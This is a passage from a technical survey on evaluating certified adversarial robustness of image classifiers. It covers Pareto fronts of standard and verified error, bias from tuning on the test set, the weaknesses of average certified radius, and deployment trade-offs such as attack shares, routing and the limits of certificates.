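| CROWN-IBP | 20.51% / 39.06% | 38.57% / 65.22% | 67.62% / 77.80% |
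| SABR | 16.90% / 35.51% | 40.88% / 65.04% | 57.73% / 71.14% |
| MTL-IBP | 18.46% / 35.39% | 41.18% / 64.26% | 60.20% / 69.33% |

At ε = 2/255, only SABR and MTL-IBP contribute to the combined front. SABR has the lowest standard errors, and MTL-IBP has the lowest verified error, by only 0.12 points. The same two methods make up the front on Tiny ImageNet, where MTL-IBP's lead in verified error is 1.81 points.

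At ε = 8/255, the lowest verified errors of all four methods are within one point of each other, compared with a spread of almost nine points at 2/255. IBP and CROWN-IBP do best when standard error matters most, and SABR and MTL-IBP when verified error does. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this radius has stalled, with only marginal improvement since IBP training was introduced, and that earlier papers overstated the advances. IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP also produce very similar results on MNIST at ε = 0.3.

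They compare their fronts with published results as well. These are some of the networks they selected for comparison with CTBENCH, each given as standard error / verified error:

| Setting | Training | CTBENCH | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 32.40% / 42.89% | 23.67% / 39.06% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 22.14% / 36.39% | 19.85% / 35.56% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 21.18% / 35.59% | 20.13% / 35.46% |
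| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 51.49% / 64.72% | 49.02% / 64.65% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 47.29% / 64.66% | 43.94% / 65.74% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 45.72% / 64.59% | 45.82% / 64.73% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 69.42% / 79.04% | 57.90% / 72.58% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 64.03% / 72.27% | 60.25% / 69.33% |

CROWN-IBP, an old method that earlier work had tuned badly, improved the most at ε = 2/255. At 8/255, IBP improved and MTL-IBP did not, so IBP's disadvantage in standard error relative to MTL-IBP shrank from 5.77 to 3.20 points, at nearly equal verified error. IBP and CROWN-IBP improved partly because later papers had dropped the clean loss from training, and shifting gradually from clean to verified loss worked better in the search.

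Two of the SABR results need more caution. The comparison overstates the gain on Tiny ImageNet because it omits a result from De Palma and colleagues, who had already reached 61.32% standard error and 74.15% verified error with a smaller box. Measured against that result, the gain is 3.42 points of standard error and 1.57 of verified error. At ε = 8/255, the search limited SABR's box to half the full radius, while the CTBENCH network used 0.7 of it. The SABR network with the lowest verified error used the largest box allowed, so a wider range might have extended SABR's front.

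### Tuning on the test set

Researchers in this field commonly choose their settings by their results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments to keep them comparable, though they call the practice "clearly problematic". The test set is meant to predict performance on new images, but when a network is chosen for its score on the test images, a little of that score is probably due to luck.

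Suppose 300 networks all have a true verified error of 36%. Measured on 10,000 images, each network's verified error has a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. If these measurements varied independently, the lowest of the 300 would be about 34.6%, even though that network is no better than the rest. In practice, the bias from picking the lowest is smaller, because networks tend to fail on the same images. At ε = 8/255, Mao and colleagues found 5,206 CIFAR-10 images that none of six networks could certify, compared with about 766 expected if the failures were independent.

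To measure the effect, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside as a validation set. They chose settings using those images, then evaluated the resulting networks on the test set. They report in the main text that the fronts tuned on the test set always strictly dominated those tuned on the validation set, but in the appendix they report this only for most cases at ε = 8/255. They infer that earlier papers substantially overestimated how well certified networks perform on new images.

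The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is uncertain. Setting images aside also leaves fewer to train on, which by itself tends to raise both errors. Retraining with the chosen settings on the full training set would separate the two effects.

Tuning on the test set does less harm to comparisons within the study, where every method had the same 300 trials, than to comparisons with older papers. The more settings developers try, the more their method can gain from luck. A developer who needs to know how well a network will perform in use should tune on a validation set and use the test set only once, for the final measurement.

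Chance also affects the results through training seeds, because the search trains each combination of settings only once. When Kaulen and colleagues averaged the three-seed reruns mentioned earlier, the networks from their ε = 2/255 fronts no longer formed a front, since some dominated others. They therefore treat differences from published results as significant only above 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation in those reruns. This threshold is lenient, because Mao and colleagues measured standard deviations of up to 0.72 points, and the difference between two single runs varies more than either run does.

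### What the protocol costs

The running times that Kaulen and colleagues give for their three main benchmarks add up to about 14,700 hours. Each job used one data-centre GPU, so a single GPU would need about 20 months to run them all. Searching and complete verification each take roughly half of that time. They point out that their number of trials is close to that of CTBENCH, which needed up to 250 evaluations for a single configuration, but concede that the computation needed for fair evaluation may exclude groups without large computing facilities.

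To save compute, they recommend shortening the verifier's time limit before cutting the number of trials. Fifty trials per seed usually gave a good approximation of the front. The second fifty enlarged the hypervolume by 0.6% to about 9%, with the largest gain for SABR on Tiny ImageNet.

Varying only the weight on the verified loss takes much less compute. As a baseline, Kaulen and colleagues trained MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 with 20 values of this weight, α, and used De Palma and colleagues' published values for all other settings. The full search was competitive with this baseline at both radii, and in places better at ε = 2/255, when both were evaluated with fast bounds. A developer with good starting settings can therefore get a useful front from 20 training runs instead of 300, but such settings may not exist for a new dataset or architecture.

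Kaulen and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to new methods, other datasets or attacks that the ℓ∞ norm doesn't describe. In a preliminary comparison of architectures at ε = 2/255, a wider network gave very strong trade-offs, but smaller ones also contributed to the front, so a ranking of methods on one architecture may not hold on another.

### Average certified radius and other single numbers

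The hypervolume is a single number, and two fronts with the same area can suit quite different applications. Other summaries, such as the ART score, compress the results further. ART combines a classifier's accuracy with its average certified robustness, so classifiers with very different errors can receive the same score. The average also does not show how robustness varies across images.

Average certified radius (ACR) has had far more influence, mostly in research on randomized smoothing. A smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs a base network on each copy, and returns the most frequent label. If the base network gives that label with probability p, which must be at least one half, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the smoothed label cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

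R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. In practice p is estimated from a limited number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. ACR is the average of R over the test images, with a radius of 0 for every misclassified one.

ACR is attractive because it doesn't require choosing a radius in advance. But in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024), Sun, Mao and colleagues prove that a classifier that always returns the same label can have an arbitrarily large ACR if the evaluator uses enough noisy copies. The base network gives that label with probability 1, so more copies push the estimate of p closer to 1, and R grows without limit.

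They compare such a constant classifier with a useful one on a task with two equally common labels, with σ = 1. The useful classifier's base network returns the correct label with probability 0.9 for every image.

| Noisy copies per image | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, useful classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking of the two classifiers changes twice, and above 200 copies the constant classifier always ranks first. The comparison is easy using standard and verified error together. With 200 copies and a radius of 0.5, both errors are 0% for the useful classifier and 50% for the constant one.

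Gains on easy images also count far more under the formula than gains on hard ones. With σ = 1, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much to the radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76. To test whether this imbalance had shaped the field's progress, Sun and colleagues designed a training method that exploits it. Their method discards hard images partway through training, shows the network easy ones more often, and searches for noise that still causes mistakes on the easy ones. The table compares its CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5 with those of plain training on noisy images and of CAT-RS, the earlier method with the highest ACR.

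| Training | ACR | Standard error | Verified error, radius 0.25 | Verified error, radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 0.562 | 31.3% | 42.4% | 76.3% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 37.7% | 43.2% | 61.5% |
| Easy images only | 0.760 | 40.7% | 45.2% | 61.1% |

The method that ignores hard images has the highest ACR and the highest standard error. Sun and colleagues reviewed ten papers that customised their base network and claimed the best results to date, and found that seven based the claim on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius. They still credit the newer methods with some progress, because these methods lower verified error at large radii. But ACR doesn't show the accompanying increase in error on unmodified images and at small radii.

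One recommendation is to report the best certified accuracy at each radius, or the distribution of p over the test images if the number of noisy copies may vary. One method is then clearly better than another only if it does better across the whole range, as with a Pareto front.

### What a report of these errors must state

- **The errors.** Standard, attack and verified error for every network, the number of test images, and how the researchers chose them if they didn't use the full set.
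- **The allowed changes.** The norm, the radius, the pixel scale on which it applies, and whether altered pixels must stay in the valid range.
- **The verification.** The verifier, its time limit per image, the hardware, and the number of undecided images.
- **The search.** The settings tried, their ranges, the number of trials for each method, and the measure used to pick the winner.
- **The tuning data.** Whether the researchers tuned on test or validation images, and whether they retrained on the full training set afterwards.
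- **The seeds.** The number of training runs behind each figure, and whether it is an average, a single run or the best of several.
- **The trade-off.** Several networks along each method's front, or a reason for reporting only one. Any single score should come with its formula, its weights and the two errors behind it.

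## Choosing how much each error should count in deployment

A Pareto front excludes every network that another network beats on both errors. It usually leaves several candidates, and the best one depends on how often an adversary will alter the inputs and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Expected error at a given attack share

The attack share, p, is the fraction of inputs in deployment that an adversary has altered. Suppose the adversary alters inputs at random and keeps to the allowed changes. The classifier's error rate is then its standard error on the unaltered inputs and at most its verified error on the altered ones, so

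expected error ≤ (1 − p) × standard error + p × verified error

The hypothetical classifier from the first section has a standard error of 20% and a verified error of 45%. At an attack share of 10%, its expected error is at most 18% + 4.5% = 22.5%. This bound is 2.5 points above the standard error, because the attack share p multiplies only the 25-point gap between the two errors.

The formula no longer holds if the adversary can choose which inputs to attack. In the next table, s is standard error and v is verified error.

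| What the adversary controls | Highest expected error | Invented classifier, p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The change to randomly chosen inputs | (1 − p)s + pv | 22.5% |
| The change, and which incoming inputs receive it | s + p, but never more than v | 30% |
| The entire input | (1 − p)s + p | 28% |

In the second row, the adversary leaves alone the images that the classifier already gets wrong and uses every change on an image it can break. In the third row, it needs to find only one image that fails, which it can submit repeatedly. Verified error does not appear in that row's formula, so the network with the lowest standard error is the best choice against such an adversary, unless some network never fails.

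### Break-even points

Suppose one network has the lower standard error and another has the lower verified error. If the standard errors differ by Δs and the verified errors by Δv, the two bounds on expected error are equal at

p = Δs / (Δs + Δv)

Below this attack share, the network with the lower standard error has the lower bound. For COLT and CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, Δs is 5.41 points and Δv is 5.88, so the break-even share is about 0.48. With the earlier version of CROWN-IBP, it is 0.51.

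An ordinary network with a standard error of 5% and a verified error of 100% has a smaller bound than CC-IBP at the same radius as long as p is below about 0.54. An adversary would therefore have to alter more than half of all inputs before CC-IBP had the smaller bound. At ε = 2/255, where certification reduces accuracy much less, this threshold falls to 0.19.

These calculations compare upper bounds, so the network with the lower bound may still make more mistakes. The bound for an ordinary network is probably close to its true error, because attacks succeed on nearly all images. For COLT, some of the images without a robustness proof may still be robust. If so, its true break-even point with CROWN-IBP would be higher.

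### Putting a cost on each mistake

A mistake that an adversary has caused on purpose may do far more harm than an ordinary one. If it costs k times as much, the break-even point becomes

p = Δs / (Δs + kΔv)

| Lower standard error / lower verified error | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLT / CROWN-IBP, 8/255 | 0.48 | 0.084 | 0.009 |
| Ordinary / CC-IBP, 8/255 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.012 |
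| Ordinary / CC-IBP, 2/255 | 0.19 | 0.023 | 0.002 |

When a mistake under attack counts 100 times as much as an ordinary one (k = 100), CC-IBP has the smaller bound at ε = 8/255 even if an adversary alters only one input in fifty (p = 0.02). The estimate of k can therefore matter as much as the estimate of p.

The harm an error does can also vary with the label. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that sending an important email to the spam folder is worse than letting a spam email through. A developer in that position needs both errors for each label separately.

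Ranking networks by expected cost is the same as ranking them by standard error + λ × verified error, where λ = kp / (1 − p), p is the fraction of inputs an adversary alters, and k is the cost of a mistake on an altered input relative to an ordinary mistake. Total error sets λ to 1. That weight is suitable if the adversary alters half of all inputs and all mistakes cost the same, or if the adversary alters one input in eleven and mistakes on altered inputs cost ten times as much as ordinary ones.

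In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022) study the same kind of weighted sum, with robust error in place of verified error. Their data come from two bell-shaped clusters, one for each label. They prove that for any classifier, some linear classifier does at least as well on both errors, so the best trade-off can be found by adjusting a single threshold.

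In one of their examples, the cluster centres lie at 1 and −1, each cluster has a standard deviation of 1, and 20% of the inputs belong to the positive label. The adversary can move an input by 0.5. Their formulas give the following results:

| Goal | Threshold | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest standard error | 0.69 | 11.2% | 20.8% |
| Lowest sum with λ = 1 | 0.98 | 11.8% | 19.2% |
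| Lowest robust error | 1.39 | 13.7% | 18.6% |

Moving from the lowest standard error to equal weights raises standard error by 0.6 points and lowers robust error by 1.6 points. Moving from there to the lowest robust error raises standard error by another 1.9 points and lowers robust error by only 0.6. When both labels are equally common, the same threshold minimises both errors, so the developer doesn't need a weight. This result depends on the simple shape of the data. Networks trained on photographs show a trade-off even though every CIFAR-10 label is equally common.

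### How well the attack share must be known

Developers rarely know p, but they often don't need a precise figure. If an attack share above 5% is implausible and the break-even point is 19%, the choice is clear. If p is uncertain but doesn't depend on which network they deploy, its average is enough, because the bound rises linearly with p. For example, equal chances of a 1% and a 21% attack share give the same expected bound as a known share of 11%.

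The harder problem is that the attack share p may depend on the defence, because attackers may return more often to a system they can nearly always fool. At ε = 2/255 and an attack share of 10% for both networks, the bound is 14.5% for the ordinary network and 21.5% for CC-IBP. If the share stayed at 10% for CC-IBP but rose above about 17% for the ordinary network, CC-IBP would have the smaller bound. A developer should therefore estimate a separate attack share for each candidate.

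Economic incentives give some guidance on choosing p. Gilmer and colleagues note that companies often deploy malware detectors that a motivated attacker could fool, because they assume their attackers have little to gain from trying. That assumption can fail if the detector becomes popular or starts to protect something more valuable.

### Arguments for standard error

When attackers alter only a small share of inputs, most mistakes happen on unaltered inputs. A higher standard error affects every user, whereas robustness helps only when someone attacks.

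Gilmer and colleagues add that a higher standard error can also make a system less secure. In their "test set attack", the adversary submits unmodified inputs in the hope that one will be misclassified. This takes 20 attempts on average against a network with a standard error of 5%, and just over two against CC-IBP at ε = 8/255, whose standard error is 46.29%. Within five attempts, the adversary succeeds 23% of the time against the first network and 96% against CC-IBP.

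The attack requires no expertise. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples from Twitter of people fooling Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Some of the images that fooled it were ordinary photographs of things like a granola bar or a traffic cone. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that researchers should assume a defence makes a system less secure if it raises standard error, and should explain why the increase is tolerable for a given application.

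In a separate subsection, Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, argues instead that for security the number of errors matters less than whether an adversary can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them against other networks. His example is the fast gradient sign method, an attack that changes every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. The images it can produce are a tiny fraction of all possible images, yet it fools most undefended networks with very high probability.

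The test set attack also fails when the adversary can't swap one input for another. Someone who wants to post a particular banned picture gains nothing from learning that the filter misreads a different one. If the site bans users after one failed upload, they can't make repeated attempts either. Against this adversary, an ordinary network fails almost every time, while CC-IBP at ε = 2/255 fails on at most 36.22% of randomly chosen pictures if the adversary makes only allowed changes.

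A classifier with a low standard error can still be vulnerable to deliberate attacks. Gilmer and colleagues cite earlier work on a synthetic dataset in which an adversary could reliably find errors even though the network misclassified fewer than one in 100 million unmodified inputs.

### Arguments for verified error

An adversary searches for the change that does the most damage, so good performance on typical inputs offers little protection. Mangal and colleagues prove that a classifier's accuracy on attacked inputs is never below its certified accuracy, however the adversary chooses its changes. Their theorem assumes that the adversary starts from randomly drawn inputs, that inputs with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart, and that no allowed change alters the true label.

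The proof starts from the fact that, for each input, accuracy under the adversary's chosen change is at least as high as under the worst allowed change. Under the worst change, the classifier is still right on every input that it labels correctly and that has a valid proof. Averaging over all inputs gives the result. The proof doesn't depend on a particular attack, so it also covers attacks not yet invented. Attack error does not give this assurance. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later work found to be less robust than their developers had reported.

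However, verified error is an average over randomly drawn inputs. It covers an adversary who chooses the worst change to an image, but not one who also chooses the image. With a verified error of 36%, more than a third of the test images have no proof, and an adversary who can choose the image will look among those. The argument that attackers seek out weak inputs therefore counts against relying on verified error too.

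Mangal and colleagues describe a system that certifies inputs during use. It runs a verifier on each incoming input and answers only if the verifier proves that the classifier gives the same answer for every input within ε of it. If an adversary has changed the input by at most ε, the proof also covers the original, so the answer is the same as it would have been without the attack. The system can reject inputs it fails to certify or pass them to a person. Its certified answers can still be wrong, because a classifier can give the same wrong answer for every input within ε.

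The relevant verified error is then that of the verifier that will run in the product. It may be far higher than a published figure from branch and bound, which is usually too slow for live use. Mangal and colleagues report that leading verifiers could take five minutes per image to settle up to 80% of images on a small adversarially trained network.

An adversary can also attack such a system by making it refuse to answer. A classifier that is robust within ε of an image may not be robust within ε of the altered version. Robustness within 2ε of the original rules this out, because every point within ε of the altered image is within 2ε of the original. If refusals are harmful, the developer should also measure verified error at 2ε and check that the verifier can still prove robustness for altered images.

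### Arguments for attack error

Verified error can greatly overstate the risk, because many of the images without a proof may be robust. Real adversaries also have to find adversarial examples, and many will be no better at this than the evaluator's attack. In such cases, (1 − p) × standard error + p × attack error may be a better estimate of the error in deployment.

The ranking of the two CTBENCH networks from the first section depends on whether verified error or attack error is used. The adversarially trained network has a lower standard error and a lower attack error than MTL-IBP, but its verified error is about 100%. It therefore ranks higher with attack error at every attack share, while MTL-IBP ranks higher with verified error once the attack share exceeds 0.13.

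Which network would make fewer errors depends on the adversarially trained network's robust error, which nobody knows. If that error were 40%, and MTL-IBP's robust error were as high as its verified error of 35.59%, MTL-IBP would make fewer errors only at attack shares above 0.69.

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a published break-even point that uses attack error. The comparison is between an undefended network and two trained for robustness, ALP and M-PGD, under a ten-step attack. ALP is worth using only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. Like network B in the previous section, M-PGD is never the best option, whatever the weights, although it has a lower standard error than ALP and a lower attack error than the undefended network.

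Attack error can only understate robust error, and nobody knows by how much. A stronger attack on ALP would raise the 7.1%. Gilmer and colleagues describe one warning sign, hardness inversion, in which a defence appears to do better against a stronger adversary than against a weaker one. For example, an adversary who knows the network's internal values can do everything that one without this knowledge can, so the first should never succeed less often. If it does, the attack has probably got stuck, and the attack error is too low.

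A developer who knows both the verified error and the attack error can find the attack shares at which one network is certain to have the lower worst-case expected error. Network X does if its bound computed from verified error is below network Y's estimate computed from attack error. The next table applies this test to the CTBENCH pair and to two CIFAR-10 networks from Gowal and colleagues.

| Pair | Adversarially trained network is better | Undecided | Certified network is better |
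|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial / MTL-IBP, 2/255 (CTBENCH) | p below 0.13 | 0.13 and above | never certain |
| Adversarial / IBP, 8/255 (Gowal and colleagues) | p below 0.46 | 0.46 to 0.79 | p above 0.79 |

When an image has been neither proved robust nor broken by a known attack, the developer must decide whether it is more likely to be robust or breakable. If a single undiscovered attack could be disastrous, it is safer to treat all such images as breakable. If the system is easy to update and its operators would soon notice an attack, attack error may be a good enough measure.

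### Sending each input to one of two networks

A developer can deploy both an accurate network and a certified one instead of choosing between them. Müller, Balunovic and Vechev proposed such a design, ACE, in *Certify or Predict* (2021). A selector sends each input to one of the two networks. The selector can be a separate network or a rule based on entropy, which measures how evenly the certified network spreads its probabilities over the labels. When entropy is low, the certified network strongly favours one label, and the rule uses its prediction.

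*Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) combines this design with randomized smoothing. It certifies the selector's decision and the certified network's label separately, and the guarantee holds within the smaller of the two certified radii. If the selector can't make a certified decision, the system outputs a label only if both networks agree on it. Adding an accurate network takes little extra computation, because smoothing already runs the certified network on many noisy copies of each image.

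Raising the entropy threshold sends more images to the certified network. The next table gives their ImageNet results at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, converted to errors. The last column, computed from these errors, shows the attack shares at which each of the five settings has the lowest bound.

| Threshold | Standard error | Verified error | Best for attack shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accurate network only) | 16.6% | 100% | below 0.11 |
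| 0.1 | 20.0% | 71.8% | 0.11 to 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 24.6% | 64.2% | 0.38 to 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 31.2% | 60.8% | 0.66 to 0.79 |
| 1.0 (certified network only) | 42.8% | 57.8% | above 0.79 |

If the developer had to choose between the two networks, the certified one would have the smaller bound only at attack shares above 0.38. With routing, using some certification becomes worthwhile at 0.11. The developer can also change the threshold without retraining, which helps if the attack share changes. The exact boundaries are uncertain. Mangal and colleagues say researchers typically test smoothing on 500 images, 1% of ImageNet's validation set, and with that many images a certified accuracy of 28.2% has a standard deviation of about 2 points.

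Routing improves the trade-off by lowering standard error on images that the certified network would have misclassified. It can't lower verified error below that of the certified network alone when the accurate network has no proofs.

Neither component's errors are enough to evaluate the combined system. Suppose a selector sends 500 of 1,000 images to the certified network, which labels 450 correctly, 400 of them with proofs of robustness. Of those 400, 360 also have a proof that no allowed change alters the selector's decision. The other 500 images go to the accurate network, which labels 460 correctly, without proofs.

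- The standard error is 9%, from 50 mistakes by the certified network and 40 by the accurate one.
- The verified error is 64%, because only 360 images have both proofs. Ignoring the selector would give 60%, which is too low. On the other 40 images, an adversary might get the selector to switch to the accurate network and then fool that.
- The attack error must come from attacks on the whole system. A selector that outputs only 0 or 1 gives PGD no useful gradient, so the evaluator also needs attacks that try to force a switch.

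### Mixing the outputs of two networks

In *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) run a standard network and a robust network on every input and average their probabilities, with weight α on the robust network and 1 − α on the standard one. Neither network needs further training.

The standard network's probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so even under attack it can contribute at most 1 − α to the difference between two labels. The robust network contributes α times its margin, which is its probability for its predicted label minus its probability for any other label. The mixture is therefore certain to keep the robust network's label if α is at least one half and the margin stays at or above (1 − α)/α under every allowed change to the input, with ties going to that label.

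At α = 0.8, the required margin is 0.25. Suppose the robust network gives a cat picture a 40% chance of being a cat and 50% of being a dog, while the standard network is certain that it shows a cat. The mixture gives 52% for cat and 40% for dog, which corrects the robust network's mistake. But if the robust network is right with a margin of only 0.2, an attack on the standard network could change the mixture's answer, even if the robust network's own answer is proven to be robust.

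Mixing can also shrink the radius of a guarantee. Suppose the robust network's margin is 0.6 and can fall by at most 1 per unit of distance the input moves. On its own, the network is certified to a radius of 0.6. In a mixture with α = 0.8, the guarantee holds only until the margin falls to 0.25, so the certified radius is 0.35. A developer must therefore recompute verified error with the larger required margin instead of reusing the robust network's figure.

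Standard error and attack error must also be measured again on the mixture. Bai and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 the mixture can approach the standard network's clean accuracy while resisting attacks nearly as well as the robust network. They convert the averaged probabilities back into scores with a logarithm, which leaves the predicted label unchanged and lets existing gradient-based attacks run on the whole mixture.

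## What a verified-error figure does not cover

Verified error bounds the damage from an attack only if the inputs resemble the test images, the attacker stays within the radius, and the attacker's change does not alter the correct label. A deployed classifier can receive inputs that break any of these conditions. It also has to work without the correct labels that evaluators use to compute verified error.

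### Certificates without labels

On a test set, the verifier tries to prove that the classifier returns the correct label under every allowed change to the input. In operation, the correct label is unknown, so a proof, or certificate, shows only that the classifier's answer stays the same under allowed changes to the input it received, and that answer may be wrong.

The invented classifier from the first section mislabels 200 of 1,000 images and has proofs for 550 others. The usual evaluation never runs the verifier on the 200 mislabeled images. If the verifier could prove the wrong answer stable on 80 of them, the deployed system would certify 630 images, and 80 of those answers, or 12.7%, would be wrong. Verified error is 45% whether 0, 80 or 200 of the mistakes can be proven stable, so the share of wrong answers among the certified ones could be anywhere from 0% to 26.7%. A developer can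 measure this share by also running the verifier on the misclassified test images, using the predicted label in place of the correct one.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that research papers blur this difference. Papers usually describe a certified radius as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but strictly it is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that gets a different label. If an attacker has already fooled the classifier, that nearest input may be one that the classifier gets right. They prove in their first theorem that a certificate alone doesn't reveal whether someone has attacked the input. They illustrate this with a smoothed version of the constant classifier discussed earlier, which gets a certificate for every input although its answers carry no information.

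The guarantee that Mangal and colleagues give for systems that answer only certified inputs, described in the previous section, does not contradict this result. They guarantee that no input that gets an answer is an adversarial example, but they assume that the attacker stays within ε and mean only that the attack has not changed the answer.

Suppose an attacker moves a cat picture along a line on which people always see a cat. The picture starts at −0.3, the classifier switches from "cat" to "dog" at 0, and ε is 0.5. A move of 0.5 takes the picture to 0.2, where the classifier answers "dog" but the verifier can't certify the answer, because inputs labeled "cat" lie within 0.5 of that point. A move of 0.9 takes the picture to 0.6, where the "dog" answer is certified. An attacker must always move the input by more than ε to get a certificate for a changed answer. That may not be much of an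 obstacle, since Cullen and colleagues note that certified radii are often small enough for attacks outside them to be imperceptible.

Cullen and colleagues accept the guarantee for an attacker known to stay within ε, but conclude that a missing certificate is the only reliable information a deployed system gets from certification. However, a missing certificate is weak evidence of an attack. The verifier does not certify 250 of the 800 unmodified images that the invented classifier gets right, and an attacker can also cause refusals on purpose, as the previous section described.

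Certificates can help an attacker, who can skip the region that a certificate rules out and search beyond it. Cullen and colleagues cite their own earlier work on such attacks and recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. Hiding certificates does little to stop an attacker who has a copy of the network and can compute them. A system that refuses uncertified inputs also reveals, each time it answers, that the certified radius is at least ε.

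No useful classifier can have a certificate for every possible input. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) examines a definition that requires the prediction to stay constant around every input, and calls efforts to certify robustness "necessarily futile". When inputs vary continuously, only a constant classifier meets this definition, because any other classifier has a boundary between labels, and a tiny step can change the label of an input beside it. One example in the paper is a classifier with a single input that switches labels at about 0.69. It classifies all five training points correctly, but a change of 0.1 can alter its label at 0.7.

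That verdict is too broad for verified error, which only counts the test images that lack a proof. Classifiers can also meet a version of the global requirement. Cullen and colleagues describe networks with Lipschitz bounds that never give different labels to two inputs within ε of each other, because the networks can abstain on inputs near a boundary.

### Criteria for practitioners and expectations of users

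Cullen and colleagues also argue that practitioners lack clear criteria for choosing a certification method. Papers rarely compare the computing resources that different methods need. Randomized smoothing runs the network many times, but a developer can spread the runs over any number of GPUs, and each GPU needs only enough memory for the network. IBP usually needs a single pass, but its bounds take a lot of memory, which limits the size of the network. VNN-COMP, a verification competition that began in 2020, compares success rates and running times under common conditions, but it leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz methods.

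The certified radius is also hard to interpret, because an image may have many other clean images within a distance of 2 or none, depending on the dataset. Cullen and colleagues doubt that results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet carry over to practitioners' own data.

Their last concern is with users, who may take the word "guaranteed" to cover every kind of attack and drop other security measures. They call this security theatre. For each gap they propose a remedy:

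| Gap | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| A certificate doesn't separate clean inputs from attacked ones | Use it as one signal among several, alongside rules, screening and human operators |
| Papers rarely compare costs | Report memory, computing time and possible parallelism in a shared framework |
| Benchmarks may not resemble real data | Test on more varied data, map which inputs a dataset covers, and explain what a radius means on it |
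| A certificate covers one norm | Certify against the changes that attackers are likely to make, and combine several certificates |
| Most work concerns classifiers | Extend certification to other kinds of model |
| Research code is not ready for secure use | Develop open code that others can audit |
| Users expect too much | State the threat model, the radius and the data behind every guarantee |

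Their example to follow for secure code is OpenDP, a software project for differential privacy, which limits what published statistics can reveal about any one person. Researchers in that field looked closely at how systems worked in practice and found rounding errors that could break guarantees proved on paper.

Cullen and colleagues accept the objection that partial protection is better than none, but think users are likely to misread it. They support this mainly by analogy with differential privacy, where a guarantee can end up being used as advertising, rather than by observing people who use certified classifiers. The concern is a reason to word claims carefully, which takes little effort. For the MTL-IBP network in CTBENCH, an accurate claim would be that on 64% of CIFAR-10 test images, no change of up to 2/255 per colour value makes the classifier wrong.

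### Choosing the radius and the norm

Verified errors at different radii are not comparable, and the ranking of two networks can change with the radius. In the smoothing results given earlier, the network trained on plain noise had a slightly lower verified error than the CAT-RS network at a radius of 0.25 but a much higher one at 1.0.

The norm also limits what a certificate covers. Cullen and colleagues work out how far a certificate in one norm protects against an attacker who uses another. An ℓ∞ certificate of radius r covers every ℓ2 change up to r, but an ℓ2 certificate of radius r covers ℓ∞ changes only up to r/√d, where d is the number of values in the image. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes only up to about 2.3/255. For ImageNet images at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 covers about 0.7/255, which is less than one step on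 the pixel scale.

An ℓ∞ limit has a different weakness in that it excludes some changes nobody would notice, such as an attacker changing a single colour value by 9/255 when the radius is 8/255.

Real attackers don't have to keep their changes small in any norm. Mangal and colleagues list attacks that use glasses and T-shirts to fool face recognition, and patches to make a car's vision system read a stop sign as a speed limit. An attacker can also rotate or shift a picture, which changes many pixels by large amounts but not the content. Cullen and colleagues add other attacks, such as planting a hidden weakness in a model or stealing the model. Even a verified error of 0% at 8/255 would not limit the success of any of these attacks.

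### When the correct label changes within the radius

A larger radius covers more attacks, but at some point the allowed changes can turn one object into another. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied this problem on MNIST. They looked for allowed changes that make people see a different digit while the classifier keeps its old answer. They call the resulting images invariance adversarial examples.

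The automated method takes a test image and finds the training image of another digit that comes closest to it after small rotations and shifts. It then alters the test image to resemble that digit, within the radius. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test images by hand in an image editor that kept the changes within the radius. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new label.

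| ℓ∞ radius | Success, automated | Success, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Every evaluator gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered images, and more than 90% of the evaluators agreed on the other two.

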